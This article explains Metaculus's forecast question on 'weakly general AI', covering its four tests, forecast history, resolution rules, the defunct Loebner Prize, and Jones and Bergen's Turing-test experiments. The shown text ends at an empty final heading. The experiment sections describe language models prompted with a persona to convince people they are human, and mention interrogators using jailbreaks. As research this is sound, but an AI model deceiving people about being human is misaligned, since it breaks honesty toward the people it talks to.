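# The Metaculus Question on Weakly General AI: Its Four Tests and the History of Its Forecast

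## The question and the platform that asks it

Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events and earn scores for their accuracy. In Metaculus question 3479, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), users estimate when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first such system. The question had forecasts from 1,663 people by July 2025.

Researchers usually call an AI program narrow if it does one kind of task, such as recognising speech, and general if it can reason across as many kinds of task as a person can. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for the second sort. "Weakly general" AI is a lower bar, and on Metaculus the phrase has a fixed meaning: one system that meets four criteria. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces them in full. In short:

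- The system must pass a Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize for chat programs.
- It must score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve by common sense.
- It must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working from images of the pages.
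- It must learn the Atari video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The question's author described all four tests as easy for a typical college-educated person, but in January 2020 they belonged to different branches of AI research. The strongest game-playing programs came from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward signal such as the game score, and gradually learns to favour the actions that raise it. Conversation, pronouns and written mathematics are tasks for language models. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and a model that does this well enough can also answer questions and work through problems. Many newer ones also accept images.

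A language model on its own only turns input into output. To play a video game, it needs a harness, which is software that feeds it screenshots, stores its notes and carries out its button presses. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) uses a near-synonym, "scaffold", for a program that leads a model through a long research task with prompts and tools. The criteria rule out a bundle of specialised programs, one per test, so adding a separate game-playing program to a chat program would not meet them.

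### From many forecasts to one date

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched Metaculus in 2015. Anyone can register and forecast. The site resembles a prediction market, where traders buy and sell shares in an outcome and the price serves as a probability, but Metaculus users stake no money. They submit probabilities directly, and the site combines them. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists their rewards as a place on accuracy leaderboards, medals, cash prizes in some tournaments, and the satisfaction of being right.

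A forecast on a yes-or-no question is a single percentage. For a question about when something will happen, each user instead enters a probability distribution, a curve over the possible dates that is higher where the user thinks the event is more likely. According to Metaculus's help pages, a user can build the curve from up to five humps and give each its own weight. Someone who expects weakly general AI either by 2028 or only after a stall of decades could enter one hump for each possibility and put, say, 70% of the weight on the first. The ends of the range can also be open, so that users can place some probability beyond the last date on the chart.

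The site combines individual forecasts into a community prediction, which it describes as based on the median of users' forecasts weighted by recency. A median is the middle value when the values are put in order. The help pages illustrate it with a yes-or-no question and three imaginary users. Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the community prediction starts at 70%, halfway between them. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, and the prediction drops to 60%, the middle of the three. When Bailey withdraws after the third day, it falls to 50%, halfway between the two remaining forecasts. The main attraction of a median is that one extreme forecast cannot move it far. If Cedar had said 1% instead of 20%, the prediction on the second day would still have been 60%.

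The example uses plain medians. On a live question, newer forecasts count for more than older ones, which lets the community prediction respond to news and reduces the influence of people who forecast once and never came back. A user who has not changed their mind can re-enter the same forecast to make it count as recent. This has no effect on the user's own score, but Metaculus recommends it in *now you can reaffirm your predictions* as a way to improve the combined forecast.

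Two other design choices affect who is in the crowd and how independent its members are. When a question opens, the site hides the community prediction for a while so that the first few forecasts do not anchor the rest. After that everyone can see it, and some users copy it. The site also leaves bots out of the combined forecast by default, so the default community prediction on weakly general AI is a forecast by human account-holders, who may get help from AI in private. The exclusion mattered little when bots were poor forecasters, but Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, including those of the Metaculus Cup, one of the site's tournaments.

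### How to read the forecast

On a date question the combined forecast is itself a curve, and Metaculus summarises it with three dates. The median date is the one by which the curve gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The lower quartile is the date for a 25% chance and the upper quartile the date for 75%. (The word "median" thus does two jobs on the site. It names a way of combining people's forecasts, and it also names the halfway date on the resulting curve. When people cite "the Metaculus median" for AI, they mean the date.)

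On 18 July 2025 the community gave a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system would appear by 28 December 2025 (the lower quartile), an even chance by 2 May 2027 (the median) and a three-in-four chance by 9 May 2030 (the upper quartile). The two quartiles were about four years and four months apart.

The lower quartile is sixteen months before the median, and the upper quartile is three years after it. Forecasts of this kind are nearly always skewed this way, because an event that has not yet happened can come only so much sooner than expected but can come much later. On the same day the community placed 1.5% of its probability beyond the year 2200. This hardly moves the median, but it would add more than two and a half years to an average, because it represents a 1.5% chance of a delay of at least 173 years.

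The median date is the midpoint of a probability distribution, not a prediction that the event will happen then. The July 2025 curve had its median in May 2027, but it put only a small probability on that month and equal probability before and after it. The median alone leaves out most of what the forecasters entered.

### Origin and first title

The question page credits the question to a user named Anthony, who is Anthony Aguirre, the site's co-founder. Aguirre is a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the effects of powerful technologies. The subtitle of his *Keep the Future Human* (2025) is a call to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence, but the question is neutral in tone. Users can forecast on it until 1 January 2200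 unless Metaculus resolves it sooner.

Aguirre introduced the question by describing a disagreement among experts. In one survey he cited, half of AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth did not expect the chance to reach 50% until 2100 or later. In another, the combined forecast had a lower quartile of 2040 and an upper quartile well past 2100. Aguirre wrote that it would be nice to tighten these intervals considerably, and he posed the question to the Metaculus community.

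In July 2025 the spread was a little over four years, much narrower than in those surveys. Some of the narrowing must come from five years of progress in AI, which made the event look closer. Much of it comes from the difference between the questions, since the surveys asked about machines able to do most or all human work and Aguirre asked about four tests. Forecasters can agree closely on when a machine will pass tests such as an exam and a video game and still disagree by decades about when machines could replace a surgeon or run a company.

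The question's original wording obscured this difference. An older web address for the question still contains the phrase "first artificial general intelligence system", and the early text used the same term. Matthew van der Merwe quoted that text on 8 October 2020 in a comment on *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020* (Linch, 2020), an essay on an effective altruism forum. At that point, the four criteria defined "an artificial general intelligence". Van der Merwe objected that they were quite different from what people normally mean by AGI, and he wondered how many forecasters had read the fine print. Jacob Pfau, who had raised the subject, thought most Metaculus users were used to checking how far a question's rules depart from its intent. He also defended the video game test, saying that without it the question would be far from AGI.

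### The change to "weakly general"

Metaculus does not appear to have published a date or a reason for the new name, but dated mentions narrow the period. The old definition was still in place on 8 October 2020. The new term was in use by 18 April 2022, when Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) explained that "weakly general AI" meant a single system able to do several impressive things that AI could not yet do, without matching humans in every way. Two days later, a commenter under *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* listed separate Metaculus forecasts for "general AI" and "Weakly General AI".

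The most likely explanation for the renaming is that second forecast on the list of AGI questions. Metaculus gives 23 August 2020 as the opening date of *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a harder question on the same theme. In the October 2020 exchange, Pfau mentioned a new question by Matthew Barnett that was still open for comments on its wording. This was probably the harder question, although its official opening date is some weeks earlier. Either way, the renaming came after that date, and a site with two questions about the first AGI would have had good reason to give the easier one a more modest name. The order of events fits this explanation but does not prove it, and complaints like van der Merwe's would have been reason enough to rename the question.

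Only the label changed. The four criteria that van der Merwe quoted in 2020 match the later text word for word, except that the later text defines an "AI system" rather than an "artificial general intelligence". People who had read the rules and forecast under the old title were therefore forecasting the same event.

Not everyone adopted the new name at once. On 12 April 2022, Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, presented the forecast as one for "the first AGI". He granted in a footnote that the criteria might not match the usual meaning of the term, but argued that a forecasting contest needs some objective criteria and that a system able to meet these would have immense implications anyway. Ryan Carey replied that the four tasks were already almost solved, and that a system able to do them all would still fall well short of automating all human work. Carey's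 point is the stronger one for anyone using the forecast, because objective criteria make the question answerable, but the answer covers only when a system will meet those criteria.

### The harder question

The harder question requires a machine to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it, robotically assemble a detailed model car, and earn high marks on questions from many expert fields and at least 90% on interview-level programming problems. Its tasks need only be possible for some humans, whereas Aguirre chose tasks for the weak question that a typical graduate would find easy.

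Its wording has also changed. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a mirror of the question on a prediction market, preserves an earlier version that requires at least 75% in every expert field and an average of 90%. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a copy from March 2026 that requires only the average, so a system could now do badly in one field and make up for it in others.

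In late October 2025, forecasters' median date was 17 October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for the harder question, more than five years later. Even the lower quartile for the harder question, 13 October 2028, was almost a year after the median for the easier one. Much of the gap presumably reflects the model car, the only item on either list that requires a machine to handle physical objects. Metaculus counts a question on the arrival of AGI among its most cited, so readers who see "the Metaculus AGI forecast" in a news article should check which of the two questions the journalist meant.

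A companion question on the site also still uses the old label. It asks how many months will pass between the creation of a "(weak) AGI" and that of the first superintelligent AI. In late October 2025, its 332 forecasters had a median estimate of 32.8 months, with quartiles of about 9 and 135 months.

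## What has to happen for the question to resolve

Metaculus's administrators resolve a question by recording an official answer, and forecasters then receive their scores. For the question on weakly general AI, the answer will be a date. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract that forecasters accept when they take part. Its administrators try to apply a reasonable reading of the text, so small qualifiers in the four criteria can determine whether a system counts.

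### The thresholds as written

Our World in Data's copy of the question preserves the text from March 2023. Under that text, a system must pass the Turing test "reliably", so one lucky session would not be enough, but no number of sessions or pass rate is specified. The test must be of the type that "would win" the Loebner Silver Prize, so nobody has to enter the system in the contest. How strict the test must be is open to interpretation.

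The system must score 90% on a "robust" version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. The test can use WinoGrande or any comparable data set on which people score at least 90%, a condition that excludes data sets so badly made that people fail them too.

The SAT criterion covers the full mathematics section of an exam from about 2015 to 2020. The pass mark depends on how that year's students scored, so it can vary slightly between years. In 2016 it was 600 out of 800.

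In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the system may use only the picture on the screen and the standard controls. It must visit all 24 rooms, but needs no particular score. It may use at most the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play. A computer can run an Atari game much faster than a person can play it, so a program might use up its 100 hours in an afternoon. The limit does not cover computing power or what the system learned beforehand from other sources.

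Aguirre's remark that a typical college-educated person could easily complete all four tests is only a description and adds no further threshold. The description fits the SAT criterion least well, since about three-quarters of students score below the 75th percentile by definition. But none of the tests requires expert knowledge, and one person could finish all four in under three weeks of full-time work, even with the full 100 hours of play.

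### The limit on SAT exams in the training data

The March 2023 text also required the system's training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers could train on other mathematics problems as long as these were arguably distinct from SAT questions. The limit guarded against contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data, which can let a model score well from memory.

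The limit on SAT exams in the training data was an odd safeguard, because it did not require the test exam to be one the system had never seen. A developer could in principle have trained on nine exams and tested on one of them. Checking compliance was a bigger problem, since developers seldom disclose exactly what text they train their language models on. One commenter on Victor Li's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a Manifold prediction market based on the Metaculus question, guessed that every current language model had SAT mathematics questions in its training data, and said no developer would bother to remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. If the commenter was right, a strict reading of the limit could have kept the question open indefinitely, however capable the systems became.

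The 2026 text no longer contains the limit. It is unclear when or why Metaculus removed it. Forecasters were still citing it as an obstacle in 2024, so the edit probably came later. The most plausible reason is that the limit was hard to check. The only other known change to the definition is the new label.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* strongly discourage changes to a question after it opens, because they can alter details that people have already used in their forecasts. When Metaculus does make a change like this, it typically says so in the question's text and in the comments. Dropping the limit affects which SAT scores count. A forecaster who took the limit literally in 2023 was predicting a harder event than one who read the rules in 2026, so part of any difference between their dates may come from the wording.

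### What "unified" requires

The word "unified" rules out a bundle of specialised programs. The system should be integrated enough, in the text's examples, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd schema, or to report its progress and identify objects while it plays the video game. Aguirre added that this was not really meant as an extra test of introspection. The explanations have no pass mark and need not accurately describe the computation inside the system.

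The examples show why a chat program with a separate game-playing program attached would fail, even if users saw a single product. The chat program would have no information about why the other program made a particular move, such as jumping off a ledge. A single neural network that takes in both the exam pages and the game screen and answers questions about them would clearly qualify as unified.

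A language model given extra training on exactly these four tasks would be harder to classify. The same network would perform all four, and nothing in the criteria forbids training for the tests. But the criteria also call for "a single system applicable to many problems", and a strict judge could reject a model that was good at little else.

Harnesses raise a similar difficulty, because the March 2023 text has no rule about them. A harness that only delivers screenshots and presses buttons does not seem to make the system less unified, but one that also contains a map of the game and a route-finding program is doing part of the task itself. Language models can also write programs, so a model might build its own game-playing program and run it. Whoever rules on a claim will have to decide whether that is one system or two, a question that hardly arose in January 2020. One trader on Li's market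 bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 partly because of the unity requirement, while another dismissed the requirement as somewhat subjective.

### Why the last ability sets the date

Because one system has to meet all four criteria, the question cannot resolve until the last of them is met. Suppose, with invented dates, that an AI system first meets the Winograd criterion in 2031, the SAT criterion in 2032, the conversation criterion in 2034 and the game criterion in June 2036. The earliest possible resolution date is then June 2036. That date would be the same if the three language abilities had all arrived ten years sooner, but a six-month delay on the game would move it to December 2036.

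The question could also resolve later than June 2036. If the program that explores all 24 rooms that month is a specialist that cannot hold a conversation, different systems will have met the four criteria, but no single system will have met them all. The question would then stay open until one does, say in March 2037.

The same logic applies to probabilities. Imagine a forecaster who thinks that, by the end of a certain year, AI will have met the Winograd criterion with a probability of 95%, the SAT criterion with 95%, the conversation criterion with 90% and the game criterion with 50%. The chance that AI will have met all four cannot be higher than the lowest of these, 50%. If the four events were independent, it would be the product:

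0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50 ≈ 0.41

Assuming that the four tests are independent is probably too pessimistic, because an advance in AI models often helps with several tasks at once. With three tests nearly certain to be passed and the fourth at even odds, a sensible figure is somewhere between 41% and 50%. The forecaster should then subtract something for the possibility that the abilities are spread across different systems, which puts the forecast below 50%.

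### Who decides

The March 2023 text allows two kinds of evidence. Someone can directly demonstrate a system that meets the criteria, or developers can make a "confident credible statement" that their existing system can meet them. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote. The author chooses the experts and is required only to do so in good faith.

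The developers' statement is the easier way to meet the rule, because a company would not have to publish any test results. It would have to vouch for these four abilities in particular, so a press release announcing "AGI" in general terms would not be enough. Developers gain from overstating what their products can do. Brandon Norman, a commenter on Li's market, objected to its reliance on industry experts for this reason, and compared it to asking a car salesman how good the car is. A sceptical judge would have some room to reject a developer's statement, because the rule requires it to be "credible". A company may also see no point in making such a statement, since few customers choose an AI model for its skill at a video game from the 1980s.

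Metaculus's checklist for approving new questions now advises moderators to avoid criteria that depend on a person or group saying particular words. People under pressure tend to choose vague words, which often leads to a polarised debate and an unsatisfying resolution. The checklist also advises against links to other Metaculus questions, and the video game criterion contains one. The checklist allows exceptions, and its examples suggest that it was written around 2021, after Aguirre's question opened.

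The vote departs even further from current practice. Aguirre would cast one of the three votes and choose the experts who cast the other two. Two votes decide the outcome, so he would need only one expert to agree with him. The question could remain open until 2200, but its text sets no deadline for a vote and does not provide for a replacement if Aguirre is unavailable. Under the Metaculus guidelines, a question should not give its author any authority over its resolution, and only administrators can resolve questions. Volunteer moderators may mediate a dispute but cannot settle it. An administrator would therefore have to enter the answer even after a vote, and it is unclear whether the administrators would consider themselves bound by the result.

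The committee on the weak question only settles disputes. In an older version of the harder question on general AI, a similar committee can resolve the question on its own judgement, without a demonstration or a statement from the developers.

Administrators can also resolve a question as "Ambiguous" if the evidence about what happened is missing or contradictory, or annul it if one of its key assumptions turns out to be false. In both cases forecasting ends and nobody receives a score. However, this question does not close until 2200, so administrators are under little pressure to do either. If the evidence for one system is unclear, they can wait for a better system.

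### Being able to pass and having passed

The criteria describe what a system can do, but resolution depends on what people have shown or stated about it. A model could have all four abilities on the day of its release, but if nobody tries it on *Montezuma's Revenge* and its developers make no statement, Metaculus has nothing to act on and the question remains open. A forecaster therefore has to predict human behaviour as well as technical progress, including whether anyone will bother to run a full set of somewhat dated tests on one system.

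Noa Nabeshima, a trader on Li's market, asked whether it could still resolve as a yes if nobody had run the Loebner-style test but some experts thought a system would pass it. Li replied that it would if he believed the system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. That was a looser standard than the one on Metaculus, where expert opinion matters only if there is a dispute. Li expected weak AGI to exist by the deadline, but he bet against a yes resolution because he doubted that the experts would recognise it.

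"Able to" is also hard to apply in the conversation test. Developers usually train commercial chat programs to say that they are AI and to refuse certain requests, and either behaviour would show a judge that they are programs. The underlying model might pass if its developers trained it differently. But the criteria apply to an actual system, so someone would have to build that version or show that instructions alone can change the behaviour.

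### The date that goes on record

Under the March 2023 text, the question resolves to the first date on which a talk, press release, paper or other public report described the system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes later. Suppose developers publish a paper on 10 March 2037 that describes their system's performance on all four tests. Critics argue that the system is not really unified, the dispute goes to a vote, and on 20 November the committee rules in the system's favour. The question would still resolve to 10 March 2037, at noon Coordinated Universal Time by the site's usual convention.

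The rule is harder to apply when the evidence is published in stages. Suppose instead that the developers launch the system on 10 March with results only for conversation, pronouns and mathematics. On 5 September an outside researcher shows that the same system can explore all 24 rooms, and the ruling follows in November. If "its capabilities" means the four required abilities, the recorded date should be 5 September, because no public report had covered the game until then. If it means the system's capabilities in general, the date should be 10 March, when the system was launched.

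The September date better fits the headline question of when the system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". But the text also refers to a system "subsequently judged to satisfy the criteria", which gives some support to the earlier date because it allows for a system to be described before anyone knew it qualified. The choice would matter most for a model that had been on the market for a year or more before anyone tried it on the game. If the earlier date counted, Metaculus could resolve the question to a date when most forecasters still thought the event was years away.

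## The conversation test: the Loebner Silver Prize

The conversation criterion refers to a contest that no longer runs. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, set up the Loebner Prize in 1990 with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts. The first contest took place in Boston on 8 November 1991. Judges exchanged typed messages with competing chat programs and with hidden people, and tried to tell which were which.

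The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass an open Turing test, so they made the test easier. Shieber (1994), who served as a referee, describes the easier test in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. Each program's author chose a topic, and the judges had to keep to it and converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". The organisers recruited the judges through a newspaper advertisement and picked people with no special expertise in computer science. Equipment failures reduced the number of hidden people from four to two, and press deadlines cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

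Five of the ten judges took the winning program for a person. Its author, Joseph Weintraub, had chosen "whimsical conversation" as the topic, so the program's nonsense seemed to fit. When Shieber asked him how he would have exposed the program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it would repeat it later, as ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, tended to do. The rules forbade typing gibberish. Three judges also mistook one of the hidden people, a woman talking about Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because she knew too much.

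Shieber mainly objected that the restrictions took away the judges' best means of detection and so rewarded simple tricks. He imagined a prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. Someone with springs on his shoes would win the first year, and everyone else would spend the following years building bigger springs. The organisers dropped the limit on topics in 1995, which met part of the objection.

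### The terms of the silver medal

Each year the most humanlike program won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. No program ever won silver or gold. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) reports that the silver medal came with $25,000 and required a program to convince half of the jury that it was human. The International Herald Tribune (2001) gives the same terms and adds that silver involved only text, while gold required a program to look and sound like a person. IOL's *UK university holds AI test*, a report on the 2008 contest, also gives the threshold as half the judges, but for a longer version of the test. By contrast, the BBC's live coverage in 2015 reported that any program that fooled half the judges would win $100,000 and end the competition. It probably attached the gold medal's reward to the silver medal's condition.

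The "half the judges" standard was easier to meet in the early years. Temtsin and colleagues explain that the contest at first gave a judge one conversation partner at a time, and that from 2004 judges talked to a program and a person side by side. A judge with one partner at a time could call every partner human, but a judge who had to choose between two could be wrong only by taking the person for the machine. In the paired format, a program that fools half the judges is as convincing as the people it competes with.

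The length of the conversations also changed. Judges had five minutes with each partner in 2003, more than 20 minutes with each pair from 2004 to 2007, five minutes with each pair in 2008 and 2009, and 25 minutes from 2010. The organisers shortened the 2008 test because they thought the programs were not ready for a longer one. Even so, the best program that year, Elbot, fooled only three of the twelve judges.

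The 2018 final had four judges, four programs, four people and four rounds of 25 minutes. Each program therefore received four verdicts and needed two in its favour to win the silver medal. To reach the final, a program had to answer twenty fixed questions. The *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) show that the field was weak. When the organisers asked the program Aidan for consent to record the conversation, it replied "really, tell me more" and scored zero.

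That was the last contest in the traditional form. In September 2019, members of the public, including schoolchildren, chatted with seventeen programs at an exhibition in Swansea, knowing that all seventeen were programs. There were no hidden people to compare them with. The prize then lapsed. Aguirre's question opened in January 2020, four months after the contest dropped the format that the criterion depends on.

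A criterion that requires only a *type* of test can still be met after the contest ends, unlike a question about the medal itself. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) attracted only five forecasters, whose median was July 2031. Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" in March 2025, most likely because the prize no longer existed. A more popular Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had 791 forecasters. By December 2024 it had closed with the community at 60% and was waiting for an administrator to resolve it. It is unclear whether one ever did.

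### Two readings of the criterion

On a lenient reading, a program need only meet the medal's published terms by fooling half the judges in a text conversation. Metaculus's administrators have adopted a stricter reading. They noted that Loebner judges had asked the programs Winograd schema questions, and concluded that the criterion means "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges", as opposed to one whose judges have little or no knowledge of the domain.

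In an adversarial test, the judges try to expose the machine. *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?*, a post that the forum LessWrong rejected as AI-written, quotes a definition in which the judges ask difficult questions chosen to favour the human participants.

The contest's history supports the administrators only in part. The four judges in 2013 were all professors, including the AI researchers Roger Schank and Noel Sharkey. But the organisers deliberately excluded experts in 1991, the 2014 panel included the television presenter James May, and the 2015 panel consisted of two journalists, a film director and a writer. A test "of the type" that would win the medal could therefore have expert or lay judges. Still, an administrator will enter the answer, so a forecaster should give the stricter reading more weight than the history alone would justify.

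Forecasts on another Metaculus question suggest that users do not expect the hardest kind of test. In October 2025, 175 forecasters had a median of 10 May 2029 for *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). The median for weakly general AI was 17 October 2027, about a year and a half earlier. Weakly general AI could not come first if it required an equally demanding conversation test. The two questions had different groups of forecasters, which might explain some of the gap, but most forecasters seem to have expected Metaculus to accept a shorter or easier test.

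Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of test. Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020) concerns a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Its 525 forecasters gave an 85% chance that AI would pass by the end of 2029. At the time, the median forecast for the long, informed, adversarial test implied a chance only somewhat above 50%.

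### The argument that this is the hardest criterion

A LessWrong post of 7 May 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), argued that the conversation test was the hardest of the four because it alone is adversarial. An exam has fixed questions, so a system with an odd weakness can still do well if the weakness does not come up. A judge who notices a weakness can spend the rest of the conversation on it. The post's author thought that two minutes with an unpractised judge was usually enough to tell a program from a person, and pointed out that a program in the Loebner final faced 100 minutes of questioning by experts. (Each judge divided those minutes between the program and a person, so the program's own share was smaller.)

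The author also noted that judges may take too much knowledge as a sign of a program, as the Shakespeare enthusiast had found in 1991. Steve Worswick, whose program Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, gave the example of a judge asking for the population of Norway. Answering "no idea" would seem more human than giving the exact figure, even though the figure is the better answer. Because of this, a chat program would fail as sold, but the author expected that developers could fix the problem with extra training, or perhaps with careful instructions alone.

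At the time, the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four criteria by July 2024, which the author found hard to imagine. A commenter replied that it would be more useful to imagine AI software research being completely automated by that date, because this matters more and would soon lead to a silver medal. The author answered that this was even less likely, and estimated that OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, could not come out before September 2024.

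The author was right about the date, since the question was still open a year after July 2024. The claim about two minutes was already doubtful in 2023. In the online game *Human or Not*, more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of games against a program. Those players were not experts, so the result does not settle the author's larger point that skilled judges with more time would do much better.

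### What Jones and Bergen found

The best evidence on how well language models pass for people comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who began the work at the University of California San Diego. In their early experiments, each judge had a single partner. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 convinced judges in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), the figures were 54% and 67%. GPT-4 had fooled more than half its judges, the literal requirement for the silver medal in its first decade, but people were still clearly more convincing.

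They then moved to the paired format, releasing the first results in 2025 and the full study in 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had a split screen, with a person on one side and an AI system on the other, and up to five minutes to question both in messages of at most 300 characters. The interrogator then had to say which witness was human.

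The language models played under two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some recent news and details of the game. The persona prompt also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA took part as a check on the interrogators, because a good result for a language model would mean little if they could not tell even ELIZA from a person.

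Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B reached 56% with the same persona, and ELIZA reached 23%. Jones and Bergen later ran 396 more games of fifteen minutes each, because critics might think five minutes too short. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. The table shows how often interrogators picked each system over the real person.

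| AI system | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | – |

The persona made a large difference. Without it, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games overall, and the older GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, Bergen says the models can appear humanlike but are less able to work out for themselves what that takes. This need not disqualify them, because the weak AGI question is about what a system can do, and a written instruction changes neither the model nor its training. The result also removes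 the worry, at least for these models, that commercial chat programs would fail because they admit to being AI.

A program can beat real people at seeming human because, as Jones and Bergen point out, interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and of an AI system. A witness that matches their idea of a person and doesn't match their idea of an AI system can do better than an ordinary person, who makes no special effort to do either. Some interrogators even chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI system would not be so rude.

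### Whether those results would count

On the lenient reading, GPT-4.5 has met the criterion. Judges conversed in text with a program and a person, as in the later Loebner finals, and far more than half of them chose the program as the human. The conversations lasted five minutes, the official length in the 2008 and 2009 Loebner contests. The judges had no special knowledge, but neither did the first Loebner judges.

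The results do not meet the test as the administrators interpret it. Nobody selected the interrogators for knowledge of AI, trained them, or paid them extra for a correct answer, and most did not question the witness very hard. In 61% of games the interrogator made small talk about things like the witness's day or job. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning.

The few interrogators who behaved more like hostile experts did better. Verdicts were most accurate in games where the interrogator typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message designed to override a model's instructions. Weintraub had proposed a similar approach in 1991. Jones and Bergen caution that these interrogators may have been better judges in general.

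One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post about the results, *Large language models pass the Turing test*, had already tried the online version and identified the AI in two questions. The commenter asked how many words there were in "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?" The AI answered eight and stuck to it, while the human correctly answered nine and seemed puzzled by the follow-up. This is a good example of what an informed judge does, although one game is weak evidence and a trick like this stops working once developers release a model that can count.

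Another commenter defended the result by citing Turing's 1950 prediction that, after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine. The sceptic then accepted the name "Turing test", but still thought the stricter test on Metaculus was a better sign of AGI. The sceptic conceded more than necessary, because, as *Who are you?* notes, the five minutes and the 70% come from a prediction about machines around the year 2000. Turing's actual criterion was whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as in a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman.

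### Longer tests and better judges

Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 rounds of that parlour game and 37 of the machine version, with no time limit. Interrogators picked out the man in 43% of games, about what guessing would give, and GPT-4-Turbo in 97%. The average game against the machine lasted fourteen minutes, and only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues concluded that a five-minute limit stops interrogators before they would choose to stop.

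There is only weak evidence that time explains the difference between their result and Jones and Bergen's. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model. Its prompt told it to write in formal language while making frequent grammatical errors, which is unusual for a student in a chat, and Jones and Bergen found that whether a model passes can depend on its prompt. Longer games in the Temtsin experiment were not significantly more likely to end in a correct verdict.

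The fifteen-minute games are more informative, because LLaMa-3.1-405B played with the same persona and the same kind of participants as before. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. These drops suggest that extra time helps interrogators somewhat, although LLaMa's is small enough to be chance. Both language models still did at least as well as the real people. Fifteen minutes is within the 14 to 23 minutes that Temtsin and colleagues recommend for a test that compares a machine with chance, but well short of the 25 minutes of the last Loebner finals.

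There is less evidence on expertise, and it is inconsistent. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 experiment, people who knew more about language models were better at spotting AI, as were those who had played more games. In the paired experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use had a consistent effect. But both measures were self-reported, and a psychology student who uses a chatbot every day is not necessarily an expert in how it fails. The undergraduates were more accurate than the Prolific group, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus life. That advantage would disappear if the judges and the human witnesses were strangers.

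As of May 2026, Jones and Bergen still listed tests of an hour or more, and tests with experts in AI or psychology as judges, as future work. Other researchers have studied different versions of the test. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) uses 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games to measure how well AI models can act as the judge. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) puts several people and several AI systems into the same test. Nobody appears to have published a long examination of one system by informed human judges. The models in the existing experiments are well behind the best available in late 2026, so the win rates probably understate what a current model could do with a good persona.

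### What a qualifying test would need

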